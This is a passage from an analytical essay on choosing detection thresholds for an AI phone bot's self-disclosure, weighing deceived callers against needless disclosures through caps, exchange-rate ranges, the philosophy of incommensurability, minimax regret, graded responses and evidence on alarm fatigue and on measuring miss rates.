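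Giving the phone and chat services the same 2% cap still leaves the waste described earlier if preventing one more deception takes more false alarms on the phone than in chat. A single cap on their combined misses would remove that waste, but phone callers would then face a higher miss rate than chat users. Someone who prefers separate caps must think equal protection is worth the extra false alarms, which is a reasonable view but needs its own defence.

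### Small breaches with large costs

A cap can also require many more false alarms to correct a tiny excess of misses. Suppose the cap is 1% and background noise raises B's misses from 10 a day to 10.1. If only the four settings are available, the company must move to C and add 16,830 awkward disclosures a day. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, report a similar choice between two real arrangements of a safety filter. With the first, the model answered 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of harmless ones. The second arrangement's figures were 2.4% and 10.8%. A 5% cap on harmful prompts answered would rule out the first arrangement for exceeding it by four prompts out of 720, and switching to the second would more than double the share of harmless prompts refused.

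Part of the problem is that the company has too few settings. If it could use C on about 1% of turns and B on the rest, it would correct the breach with roughly 185 extra disclosures a day. A better detector can also help. Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned the thresholds of their first arrangement together and reduced harmful answers without refusing any more harmless prompts. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) trained a model for tumour images to take the cap into account, and false positives fell by 23–42% on average at the same caps.

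These improvements take time, and some caps on misses still cause a great many false alarms. The extra false alarms may also go unnoticed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a line of work on detecting objects in images and finds only one study that reports false alarms at the detection rate it guarantees.

A company could therefore agree in advance to reopen the cap if, at the margin, it adds more than a set number of awkward disclosures per deception prevented, say 1,000. If reopening automatically loosens the cap until that number falls to the set level, callers will always get whichever rule deceives more of them, the cap or the cost ratio. The 0.5% cap adds 1,870 disclosures per deception prevented, so the company would move back to B, the same threshold it would have chosen with a cost ratio of 1,000. The 2% cap adds only 62, so it would stay, leaving 20 callers a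 day deceived where the cost ratio would have left ten. To prevent this, the company must also reopen the cap when preventing more deceptions would add few disclosures.

If the cap causes too many false alarms, it is better to start a review and keep the cap in force until the review ends. The reviewers can then consider changing the detector or the human-sounding voice before loosening the cap. They should also revisit why the cap was set. If callers accepted a miss rate on the understanding that they would hear about 30 awkward disclosures in ten years, their acceptance does not extend to 150. If the cap came from a law, the company can't loosen it, however many false alarms it causes.

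The company still has to choose the level that triggers a review, but it doesn't have to be precise. Any level between 62 and 1,870 would trigger a review of the 0.5% cap but not the 2% cap.

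## Choosing when only a range of exchange rates can be defended

Someone who can't name one exchange rate between deceptions and awkward disclosures may still rule out many. They may be sure that one deception is worse than 30 awkward disclosures but not as bad as 3,000, and have no view about the numbers in between. Perhaps they haven't thought about it enough, or perhaps there is no right number. They still have to pick a threshold, and a range is often enough to discard some settings or even settle the choice.

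### Small improvements

B and C seem incomparable under the small improvement argument, because removing ten of C's false alarms did not decide between them. A critic may object that the company just doesn't know enough about its callers. Chang answers this kind of objection in *Hard Choices* with the case of someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the improved pie still isn't tastier than the sorbet. Ignorance can't explain this, because the person is the authority on how the desserts taste to them.

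A monthly caller can run the same test. Suppose they compare ten years at B (36 awkward disclosures and an 11% chance of ever being deceived) with ten years at C (238 and 1.2%) and find neither easier to live with. The company then offers to cut C's disclosures from 238 to 230. The caller prefers 230 to 238 but still finds neither B nor the improved C easier to live with. B and C were therefore not equally good for this caller. They could be mistaken about how seriously a deception would wrong them, but they know best how much the risk and the interruptions would bother them.

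A large enough improvement to C would make it better than B. A version that still left one caller a day deceived but raised only 2,000 false alarms would be plainly better, because it would make fewer errors of both kinds. Most people would presumably call a version with the same number of deceived callers but 90,000 false alarms worse than B. For some numbers in between, neither option seems better, and philosophers disagree about how the two options then compare.

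### Raz, Chang and Broome

Raz imagines a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career is better, and a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz calls such options incommensurable and holds that reason supports both, so either choice is justified. On this view, the company could choose B or C without further argument. Raz also sees these choices as a chance for people to exercise their will instead of only responding to reasons. This idea is attractive when someone is choosing their own career, but less so when a manager is choosing whether nine strangers a day are deceived.

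Chang thinks that such options are on a par, meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. One small step along the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

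The distinction matters to Chang because she holds that only a comparison can justify a choice. If B and C stood in no relation at all, the company could not justify either. If they are on a par, it may commit to either, and the commitment gives it a new reason to keep to that choice. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she adds that forcing a ranking on such options distorts their value. On her view, the company should say that it has committed to B, rather than claim to have discovered that one deception equals 500 awkward disclosures.

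In his chapter in *Value Incommensurability* (edited by Andersson and Herlitz, 2022), John Broome argues that cases like this involve only vagueness. He treats a vague word such as "redder" as a set of exact meanings, called sharpenings, and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Each exchange rate from 30 to 3,000 could be a sharpening of "better". B is better than C at rates below 1,870 and worse at rates above it, so neither is definitely better.

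Broome's main argument is that the difficult stretch seems to have degrees. As C's false alarms fall, the case for C over B should get steadily stronger. On the vagueness view it does, because removing ten false alarms lowers the rate at which C overtakes B from 1,870 to about 1,869, so slightly more sharpenings favour C. If it were simply false throughout the stretch that either was better, the case for C would apparently stay the same. Broome grants that this is not conclusive. Chang objects that if the right choice were merely indeterminate, people could reasonably settle it arbitrarily, and hard choices would stop being hard.

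Broome's account gives a manager weaker grounds for choosing B than Raz's does, because if "better" is vague, it may also be indeterminate whether choosing B is justified. But under all three accounts, the company can discard a setting that is worse than another at every defensible rate.

### A set of exchange rates

Economists can represent preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. In 1962 Robert Aumann studied rational choice without assuming that people can rank every pair. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, under standard conditions, a set of scoring functions can represent such preferences. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected score. If each function counts a miss as a fixed number of false alarms, the set of functions amounts to a set of exchange rates.

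Suppose every defensible rate lies between 100 and 1,000. B then has the lowest total at all of them, because it has the lowest total at any rate between the break-even points of 62 and 1,870. A manager who favours 150 and a lawyer who favours 900 can therefore both choose B without agreeing on a rate.

If the range runs from 30 to 3,000, A is best at the lowest rates, B in the middle and C at the highest. Only D can be ruled out, because its total is always 99,000, while C's never exceeds 22,800 within the range. The company would have to keep D only if it thought a deception might be as bad as 79,200 awkward disclosures, or if it accepted absolute priority.

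A version of C that leaves one caller deceived is better than B at every rate in this range only if it raises fewer than 3,240 false alarms, and worse at every rate only if it raises more than 29,970. C raises 19,800, well between those limits, so whether it is better than B depends on the rate.

The exact ends of the range matter only if moving them changes which settings remain. Raising the upper end from 3,000 to 5,000 would leave the same three settings, but lowering it to 1,800 would remove C. People who disagree about the range should therefore ask whether one deception could be as bad as 1,870 awkward disclosures, and whether it could be no worse than 62.

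### Evidence about where ranges come from

The best-studied trade-offs of this kind come from cancer screening, where a false alarm means needless tests and worry, and a miss can mean death. In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) analysed postal replies from 479 American women with no history of breast cancer, who were asked how many false positives would be acceptable for each life saved. Of these women, 63% would accept 500 or more and 37% would accept 10,000 or more, while the actual number was probably between 30 and 200.

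Inexperience doesn't seem to explain these answers. Among the 76 women who had had a biopsy after a false positive, 71% would accept 500 or more false positives per death prevented, and 39% would accept 10,000 or more. The respondents didn't greatly overrate mammography either, since none believed that it removed the risk of dying of breast cancer. However, the sample was almost entirely white, and it was wealthier and better educated than the population. A later review for a Canadian task force, *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* (2024), raises a concern about bias because about a fifth of the women were under 35. It also cites two American studies of 272 women in their forties, most of whom may accept at least a few hundred false positives per death prevented. Those studies did not test for an upper limit.

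Other methods give lower numbers. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025) gave 250 women in England and Wales 12 choices, each between two imaginary tests and no screening. The tests differed in the numbers of deaths, false positives, false negatives and needless cancer diagnoses. Hall and colleagues calculated from the choices that the women would accept about 205 extra false positives to avoid one death. They compare this with an earlier choice experiment on breast cancer, which found 47.8.

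An experiment's design can limit the exchange rates it can detect. In Hall and colleagues' scenarios, the largest possible trade was 4,000 extra false positives for 10 fewer deaths, or 400 per death. A woman who would accept 500 and a woman who would accept 10,000 could therefore make the same choices throughout. An open question about acceptable numbers has the opposite weakness, because respondents can easily write down a very large one. The studies also concern different cancers and countries, so differences in method may not fully explain the gap between 48 and 10,000.

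Some people refuse to name an exchange rate. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "taboo trade-offs", which set something people hold sacred against money or convenience. In one experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a boy called Johnny or on other hospital needs. In another version, the director faced a tragic choice between saving Johnny and saving an equally sick child. Participants rated their reactions, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

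When the director weighed Johnny against money, outrage averaged 4.48 if he found the decision difficult and took a long time, and 3.23 if he decided quickly. When he weighed one child against another, the pattern reversed, with outrage averaging 3.18 for a slow decision and 4.37 for a quick one. A director who thought about the money for a long time provoked more outrage even if he saved Johnny.

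A survey that asks how many awkward conversations are as bad as one deception may well strike people as a taboo trade-off. Some will refuse to answer, and others will give an enormous number to show that they take honesty seriously. As Tetlock and colleagues note, what a community declares about its sacred values may not match what its members choose. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. A company that wanted a low exchange rate could probably get one by presenting the question as one about call quality. Crisis detection may meet less resistance, since a needless police visit and a missed suicide both involve things that people hold sacred.

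The trade-offs people state are good evidence of what they would accept for themselves. In the screening studies, the same woman could suffer either error, and neither would necessarily wrong her. A miss by the phone bot also wrongs the caller it deceives, and a thousand callers who don't mind being deceived can't waive the complaint of one who does. Callers' answers can show how much awkwardness a policy may impose in return for honesty, but not how serious the deception is.

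A spread of answers doesn't establish the required kind of range, because each of the 479 women might have had one exact number in mind. The survey would then have found disagreement, not incomparability. A better survey would ask each person for two numbers, one below which the extra false alarms are clearly worth it and one above which they clearly aren't. Even then, a company should drop answers that rest on a mistake, such as the belief that a deception is harmless if nobody notices.

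### Choosing among A, B and C

With a range of 30 to 3,000, the easiest policy is to treat all three remaining settings as permitted and pick one. This follows from Raz's view, but it gives the company little to say to the people it deceives. At setting A the company deceives 50 people a day, and the fact that A was permitted doesn't explain why it deceives 50 rather than ten.

A commitment is better if the company has reasons for it. A company that sells medical advice, for example, might choose C because it wants callers to rely on whatever the voice tells them. The reason doesn't have to show that C is better for every company. But a company could also commit to A because A protects its sales, and the commitment would not make that choice any fairer.

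A fair public procedure, such as a vote among callers, can settle the choice without claiming that one setting is best. It should offer only the remaining settings, which exclude D. If each voter votes by their own exchange rate, B loses to A only if more than half the voters have rates below 62, and to C only if more than half have rates above 1,870. Otherwise B wins. The losers can be told that their views counted equally, but a majority that rarely asks whether it is talking to a machine might still vote away the protection of those who do.

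The company can also use minimax regret. A setting's regret at a given exchange rate is how far its total exceeds the lowest total possible at that rate, and minimax regret selects the setting whose largest regret across the range is smallest. Dominitz and Manski use this standard for medical treatment because a rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice whatever the truth is. Their planner is mainly unsure about facts, such as how likely a patient is to fall ill, but they say much of their analysis also applies when the planner doesn't fully know how much each outcome matters to patients.

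For the phone bot, the largest regret always occurs at one end of the range, so two columns of totals are enough.

| Operating point | Total at a rate of 30 | Total at a rate of 3,000 | Maximum regret in false alarms | Maximum regret in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,995 | 150,495 | 127,695 | 42.6 |
| B | 3,270 | 32,970 | 10,170 | 42.5 |
| C | 19,830 | 22,800 | 17,835 | 594.5 |

At a rate of 3,000, C has the lowest total, and A's regret is 150,495 − 22,800 = 127,695. At a rate of 30, A has the lowest total, and C's regret is 19,830 − 1,995 = 17,835. B's total is never far from the lowest, so B is clearly the best choice by regret.

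The last column gives the same regrets in misses, each divided by the exchange rate that produced it. C's 17,835 false alarms at a rate of 30 become 594.5 misses, while A's 127,695 at a rate of 3,000 become 42.6. B's largest regret now occurs at the low end, where 1,275 false alarms equal 42.5 misses, so B's clear win becomes a near tie with A.

The unit matters because it determines which error's badness the company treats as fixed. If the company counts in false alarms, it assumes that an awkward disclosure is equally bad whichever rate is right, and is uncertain only about how bad a deception is. If it counts in misses, it assumes the reverse. The first assumption seems more natural for the phone bot, since most people know quite well how bad an awkward moment is. When both errors are grave, there may be no good reason to hold either one fixed.

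Minimax regret is also awkward because losing a setting that the company wasn't going to use can change which one it should choose. Suppose the company counts in misses and a fault makes C unavailable. A's maximum regret falls to 39.2 while B's stays at 42.5, so the company should switch from B to A. This violates a requirement that philosophers call contraction consistency. In the collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Anders Herlitz argues that several plausible ways of choosing between incomparable options risk violating it.

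Averaging the regrets doesn't remove the difficulty, because the winner depends on the weights. Flores and colleagues average regret over a limited range of thresholds to compare detectors whose users are unsure of the costs. If the company does this with equal weight on every threshold from 1/3,001 to 1/31, A narrowly beats B. If it instead puts equal weight on every exchange rate from 30 to 3,000 and measures regret in false alarms, B wins. Both averages cover the same range, but the first puts far more weight on low exchange rates.

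Ratios between totals do not depend on the unit, because changing the unit multiplies every total at a given rate by the same number. B's total is at most 1.64 times the lowest available, while A's can be 6.6 times the lowest and C's 9.9 times. The ratios are still partly arbitrary, since adding errors that no setting could prevent would bring them all closer to one. Even so, the comparison gives the company a fair reason to choose B, the only setting that does tolerably well at every rate in the range.

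### Switching between permitted settings

Being permitted to choose either A or C does not make it permissible to alternate between them. A company that ran A one day and C the next would average 25.5 deceptions and about 10,148 awkward disclosures a day. B has only 10 and 2,970, so alternating is worse on both errors and no exchange rate could justify it.

Slower changes can do similar damage. Broome takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student in wartime France must choose between caring for his mother and escaping to Britain to join the Free French Forces. One day he turns down a fairly safe route and stays. The next day only a more dangerous route is left, and he takes it. Neither decision seems wrong by itself, but he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one.

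The phone company could do the same if it moves from B to C and later wants to move back. Suppose that by then B is no longer available, and the nearest setting leaves 11 callers deceived and produces 3,100 awkward disclosures. C is better than this setting only at rates above 1,670, so neither is better throughout the range and the switch seems permissible. After two permissible switches, the company makes more of both errors than it did at B.

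Chang's remedy is for the company to commit to C, which would give it a reason to stay there. Broome replies that this is only a partial solution, because C and the new setting may still be incomparable even with that reason counted. He has also suggested that dropping an intention without reconsidering it is irrational, but he considers this weak protection, since people can always reconsider.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another of Broome's suggestions that is more useful to a company. Someone who chooses law over music has also chosen it over every worse musical career, so they can take up a worse one later only by rejecting their first decision. Likewise, the managers who left B for C would have to admit that leaving B was a mistake before accepting a worse version of it. They should therefore first find out whether they can restore B, and compare any proposed setting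 with the ones they gave up as well as the current one.

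## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

Every rule so far for setting a threshold assumes that the phone bot says "I am an AI" when the trigger fires. Changing that response can ease the conflict even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the company shortens the disclosure to a few words inside an ordinary reply ("As an AI, I can't see the stockroom, but..."), and callers find this a tenth as annoying. Moving from B to C then adds as much annoyance as 187 of the old disclosures for each deception prevented. If the managers agree that one deception is as bad as somewhere between 200 and 1,000 of the old disclosures, they would all have chosen B before and would all choose C now.

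American tornado warnings have changed in a similar way. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004, when warnings covered whole counties, people spent an average of 234 million hours a year under them, worth $2.7 billion. A warning that covers only the storm's likely path disturbs fewer people, even if forecasters need as much evidence to issue it.

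### A response for each level of evidence

A graded design uses a minor, reversible response at low scores and reserves an intrusive one for high scores or cases someone has reviewed. For example, a crisis service might show a helpline number after a slightly worrying message and alert a relative only when the evidence is strong.

The designer has to classify the errors separately for each response. Showing a helpline number to a user who doesn't need it is a nuisance, while sending a needless alert discloses private messages and wrongs the user. The misses differ too, because a user who needed an alert but saw only a helpline number still got some help, though too little.

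Each response also needs its own threshold. The cost-ratio rule still works if the designer applies it one step at a time, considering only what each response adds to the next weaker one. The figures below are invented and use a scale on which giving someone a helpline number they don't need counts as 1.

| Response | Badness if the user is in crisis | Badness if not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
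| Helpline number | 700 | 1 |
| Alert to a relative | 400 | 201 |

Showing the number prevents 300 units of harm if the crisis is real and causes 1 if it isn't, so the service should show it when the probability of a crisis exceeds 1/301, or about 0.3%. Escalating to an alert prevents another 300 units if the crisis is real and causes another 200 if it isn't, so its threshold is 200/500, or 40%. Without a helpline number to offer, the service would have to choose between an alert and nothing, and the threshold for an alert would fall to about 25%. Having the number therefore spares users an intrusive alert when the probability of a crisis is between 25% and 40%. Someone who refuses to weigh needless alerts against missed crises can still accept the first calculation, where the false alarm is only a nuisance.

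Experiments suggest that people can respond more sensibly to graded warnings. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports an experiment in which 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. An alarm system flagged 68 of every 100 containers as faulty, and 43% of those alarms were correct. Students who saw only one kind of alarm acted on 38 of the 68. Another group saw the same 68 divided into 16 red alarms, 88% correct, and 52 yellow warnings, 29% correct. They acted on all 16 red alarms and 12 of the yellow warnings.

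The second group made fewer needless repairs but did not miss significantly fewer faults. According to the system's accuracy figures, about half of the correct alerts were yellow, and the students ignored most of the yellow alerts. A response to weak evidence should therefore be something that works without a busy person choosing to look into it, such as a helpline number.

Weak warnings don't necessarily dull the response to strong ones, at least for a while. In *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (2004), Lee, Hoffman and Hayes had 40 drivers deal with email while driving in a simulator. Half received a graded warning, which grew stronger with the danger, 21 times, while the others received a single-stage warning three times. When the car ahead finally braked hard, three drivers with graded warnings crashed, compared with seven with single-stage warnings. That difference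 could be chance, but the graded group also kept a larger safety margin in the emergency. In a second experiment, drivers trusted graded warnings more. The drives took under an hour, so they can't show how people would react after months of weak warnings.

### What a second check adds and removes

An intrusive response often has to wait for a second check. Suppose the phone company uses C as a first stage, catching 999 of the 1,000 sincere questions and raising 19,800 false alarms. A second check then keeps 98% of the sincere questions caught and clears 90% of the false alarms.

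| Arrangement | Misses per day | False alarms per day | True-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 1 | 19,800 | about 4.8% |
| C with the second check | about 21 | 1,980 | about 33% |
| B alone | 10 | 2,970 | 25% |

The first stage misses one real case, and the check wrongly clears 2% of the other 999, or about 20. Compared with B, the two stages produce a third fewer false alarms but leave about twice as many callers deceived. Designers tend to overlook these extra misses because a review seems only to remove mistakes.

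In general, if the first stage has miss rate m₁ and false-alarm rate f₁, and the second has m₂ and f₂, the combined rates are

miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂ and false-alarm rate = f₁f₂.

The second check can only raise the miss rate, and to miss no more questions than B, it would have to keep about 99.1% of the real cases. The designer must also measure m₂ and f₂ on cases that get past the first stage. Those include the ordinary turns that sound most like sincere questions, so a check that does well on everyday speech may do much worse on them.

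The second check does add information. Choosing randomly between A and B, with the odds set to give the same 21 misses, would raise about 2,290 false alarms, some 310 more than the two stages. But compared with B, the two stages avoid only about 90 awkward disclosures for each additional deception, so anyone who thinks one deception is worse than about 90 awkward disclosures should prefer B.

A graded response removes most of this difficulty. The bot could include the short disclosure in its reply whenever the first stage raises an alarm, and use the second check only to decide who hears a fuller explanation. The 20 callers whom the second check wrongly clears would still learn the truth, but in less detail.

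### Asking, reviewing or waiting

| Second check | Delay | Privacy | Main source of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the person | Seconds, if they are still there | Nobody else sees the conversation | People deny it or give up |
| Human review | Often minutes or hours | A stranger reads the conversation | Reviewers overlook real cases |
| Waiting for more evidence | As long as the wait | Monitoring continues | The harm happens first |

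Asking the user is the least intrusive check, but it is only worth doing when the question is much less of a burden than the response. "Are you asking whether I'm a person?" takes as long to say as "I am an AI", so the bot might as well disclose. Asking makes more sense before alerting a relative, though a user who fears that alert has a reason to deny being in danger.

Human reviewers are slower and also make errors. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed patients in a children's hospital, and trained research assistants judged from the recordings which monitor alarms had called for action. A physician later checked their judgments and found that they had correctly classified 96.8% of the alarms that called for action and 96.9% of those that did not. Agreement may have been higher because the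 physician was checking their judgments rather than starting afresh. If reviewers did equally well on C's alarms, they would leave about 33 misses and 614 false alarms a day.

C's reviewers would also have 20,799 alarms to check each day. At a minute each, that is about 347 hours of work, and callers would not wait on the line for the result. Review is more practical for rarer, more serious decisions, such as OpenAI's crisis alerts. It is also morally troubling, because about 95% of the conversations C's reviewers read would be false alarms. If reading a private conversation without consent wrongs the person, the reviewers would commit thousands of such wrongs a day to prevent what may be only a nuisance.

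Waiting before responding works when false alarms stop on their own and real ones continue. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* notes that the readings behind alarms that need no action usually return to normal within seconds. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, 28.4% of 6,571 alarms were momentary. A short delay could silence many of these, but that may not be enough to restore staff's attention. One intensive care unit added a ten-second delay to its oxygen alarms, along with many other new settings and staff training, and *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* concludes that the changes were not enough to address alarm fatigue. Waiting is also a poor check for the phone bot, because if it answered only callers who asked twice, anyone who asked once and let the matter drop would stay deceived.

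### When false alarms make people stop responding

A false alarm may also do damage later if the people who hear it become slower to act on a real one. This is the cry-wolf effect, called alarm fatigue in hospitals.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado follows) was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal.

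In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) examined how people responded to warnings, which casualty figures don't show. They surveyed 804 people by telephone soon after 17 weather events. People whose county had a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher had roughly 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. But after controlling for other factors, respondents' impressions of how often false alarms occurred did not correspond to the actual ratio, and about 65% thought there were few or none. It is unclear how a ratio that people don't notice could change their behaviour, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution. Only 11% of the households they sampled responded.

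Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States across four surveys and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. The actual share of warnings that were false did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to heed future warnings, though 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, which would delay their response. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false, so the surveys may have had little chance to detect a difference.

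American forecasters have nonetheless raised their threshold for issuing a warning. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now miss more tornadoes and raise fewer false alarms. Simmons sees merit in that, but his earlier estimates implied that fewer false alarms would save roughly as many lives as would be lost to poorer detection.

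Bonafide and colleagues used 210 hours of hospital video to time how long 36 nurses took to reach a child after a potentially critical alarm. In intensive care, the modelled time was 2.8 minutes when there had been fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes when there had been 80 or more. On an ordinary ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was, so fatigue is only one possible explanation.

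A larger study by the same group, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), found that fewer than 1% of alarms called for action. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, taking 1.2 minutes compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to needless alarms may affect response times more than exposure in the last few hours.

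Evidence from computer reminders to clinicians is also mixed. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed 1.27 million reminders shown to 112 clinicians. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting one, and each five-point rise in the share of repeats with a 10% lower likelihood. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. People installing phone apps, by contrast, heeded privacy warnings less and less over three weeks, though the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Habituation to ordinary notifications may also carry over to security warnings that people have never seen. In a graded design, serious messages should therefore look very different from frequent, minor ones.

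People's reactions also depend on whether they can see why an alarm went off. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested collision warnings on 64 drivers in a simulator. Two groups had systems that were right only 29% of the time, so an error count would not distinguish them. Drivers trusted the system less and responded less to later warnings when the needless alarms came at random, but trust and compliance grew when each needless alarm had a visible cause, such as a car parking nearby.

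### When a nuisance causes violations

When a correct alarm works only if someone acts on it, and that person also has to sit through the false alarms, a designer must count false alarms as a cause of misses. If each false alarm causes d further misses on average, and one miss is as bad as the annoyance of k false alarms, then a false alarm is on average 1 + dk times as bad as its annoyance alone. For example, if k is 1,000 and every thousand false alarms cause one further miss, each false alarm is on average twice as bad as its annoyance alone.

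Suppose the phone bot signalled a human operator to break in and tell the caller, instead of disclosing by itself. At B, if operators act on 98% of correct signals, about 30 callers a day remain deceived. If the 19,800 false signals at C reduced that share to 95%, about 51 callers would remain deceived, and C would be worse on both errors. Even someone who gives absolute priority to preventing deception should then choose B, because the extra false signals at C would lead operators to miss more of the correct ones.

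C catches only nine more sincere questions than B, so a fall of less than 1% in the operators' response would cancel its advantage. The surveys by Lim and colleagues could not rule out an effect that small. So before relying on a very sensitive trigger, a designer needs evidence about the people who will answer it, not just a general finding that the cry-wolf effect is weak.

The phone bot as first described doesn't have this problem, because nobody has to act on its alarms. A caller who hears "I am an AI" out of place still learns the truth, as they would if the bot always disclosed it.

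## Measuring both errors and recording the choice

The calculations so far treat the phone bot's error rates as known, but a real company has to measure them. Misses are much harder to count than false alarms. At B, the bot raises 3,960 alarms a day, and staff can estimate how many are false by listening to a few hundred. The ten misses are among the 96,040 other turns, which nobody has a reason to review.

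A company that reviews only its alarms may not notice that its detector misses most real cases. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments, about 6% of them toxic. The filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones. Its accuracy looked high because most comments were harmless and the filter didn't flag them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word.

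### Ways to look for misses

The most direct method is to label a random sample of the unflagged turns. This can find any kind of miss, even one nobody has thought of, but it takes many labels. Wei and colleagues calculate that if one unflagged item in a thousand is a miss, estimating that share to within 20% takes about 96,000 labels. At B, only about one unflagged turn in 9,600 is a miss. By the same formula, the company would need about 920,000 labels, which would mean labeling every unflagged turn for more than nine days.

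The company can label fewer turns by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely. It sorts the unflagged turns into bands by score, labels some from each band and weights the results, so if it labels one turn in ten in a band, each miss it finds there counts as ten. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling, and on six Reddit forums the estimated reduction was 15–42%. A poor scoring model makes the reduction smaller but doesn't bias the result, because people still assign the labels. The method is weakest in the lowest band. If the company labels one turn in a thousand there, a single miss counts as a thousand, and the whole estimate may depend on whether the sample happens to include it.

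The sample must also include unflagged cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes a search of police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy. The validation sample over-represented reports with uncertain scores, which the analysis later corrected for, but it included only reports that an earlier stage had selected. Such a sample can be used to correct the count among those reports, but not to estimate how many relevant reports the earlier stage missed.

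Planted test cases avoid the search. If hired callers ring the bot and ask whether it is human, 299 calls provide as many known questions as labelling about 30,000 ordinary turns. But the result covers only the kinds of question that the testers ask. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, requires that test cases represent real use and that success on them carry over to cases outside the test. Questions that engineers write and read aloud in a quiet office probably leave out the phrasings, accents and background noise that the detector handles worst. Three hundred rewordings of one question also provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials.

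User reports cost little to collect and can reveal phrasings that no tester tried. However, a caller who is completely deceived doesn't know there is anything to report. Drug safety has a related problem, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The company should treat complaints as leads to investigate, not as a measure of the miss rate.

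Language models can make labelling cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform that uses one to label a sample of content every day and sends a random part of that sample to human reviewers. On expert-labelled examples, the model's accuracy was within about 3% of the human reviewers'. Human review is still necessary because a model with the same weaknesses as the detector would label the questions the detector missed as ordinary speech.

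### How many real cases a cap requires

Suppose the company checks n sincere questions and finds that the bot missed none. If the true miss rate were exactly at the cap, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − cap)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the cap, n must be large enough to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − cap)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The usual shortcut in drug safety is the "rule of three". If none of n patients has a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

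| Miss rate to rule out | Sincere questions needed, with no misses | Turns to label at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | about 15,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 0.5% | 598 | about 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 300,000 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | about 600,000 |

These are minimum figures, and even a good detector will often fail such a test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 299 questions without a miss only about 22% of the time. If it misses one, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 questions instead of 299.

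With a larger sample, the company can find some misses and still show that the miss rate is under the cap. Suppose it labels 100,000 turns drawn at random over a month, which takes about 280 hours at ten seconds each. It finds 1,000 sincere questions, ten of which the bot missed. The company can then be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1.7%, which satisfies a 2% cap. No sample could correctly show that B meets a cap below 1%, because its true miss rate is 1%.

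The company should compare the cap with this upper limit, not with the 1% it observed. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes the same test for software that reads financial documents without a person checking the result. Jawad and colleagues also certify their safety filters using upper limits, which they calculate from attacks they did not use to generate the filters' instructions.

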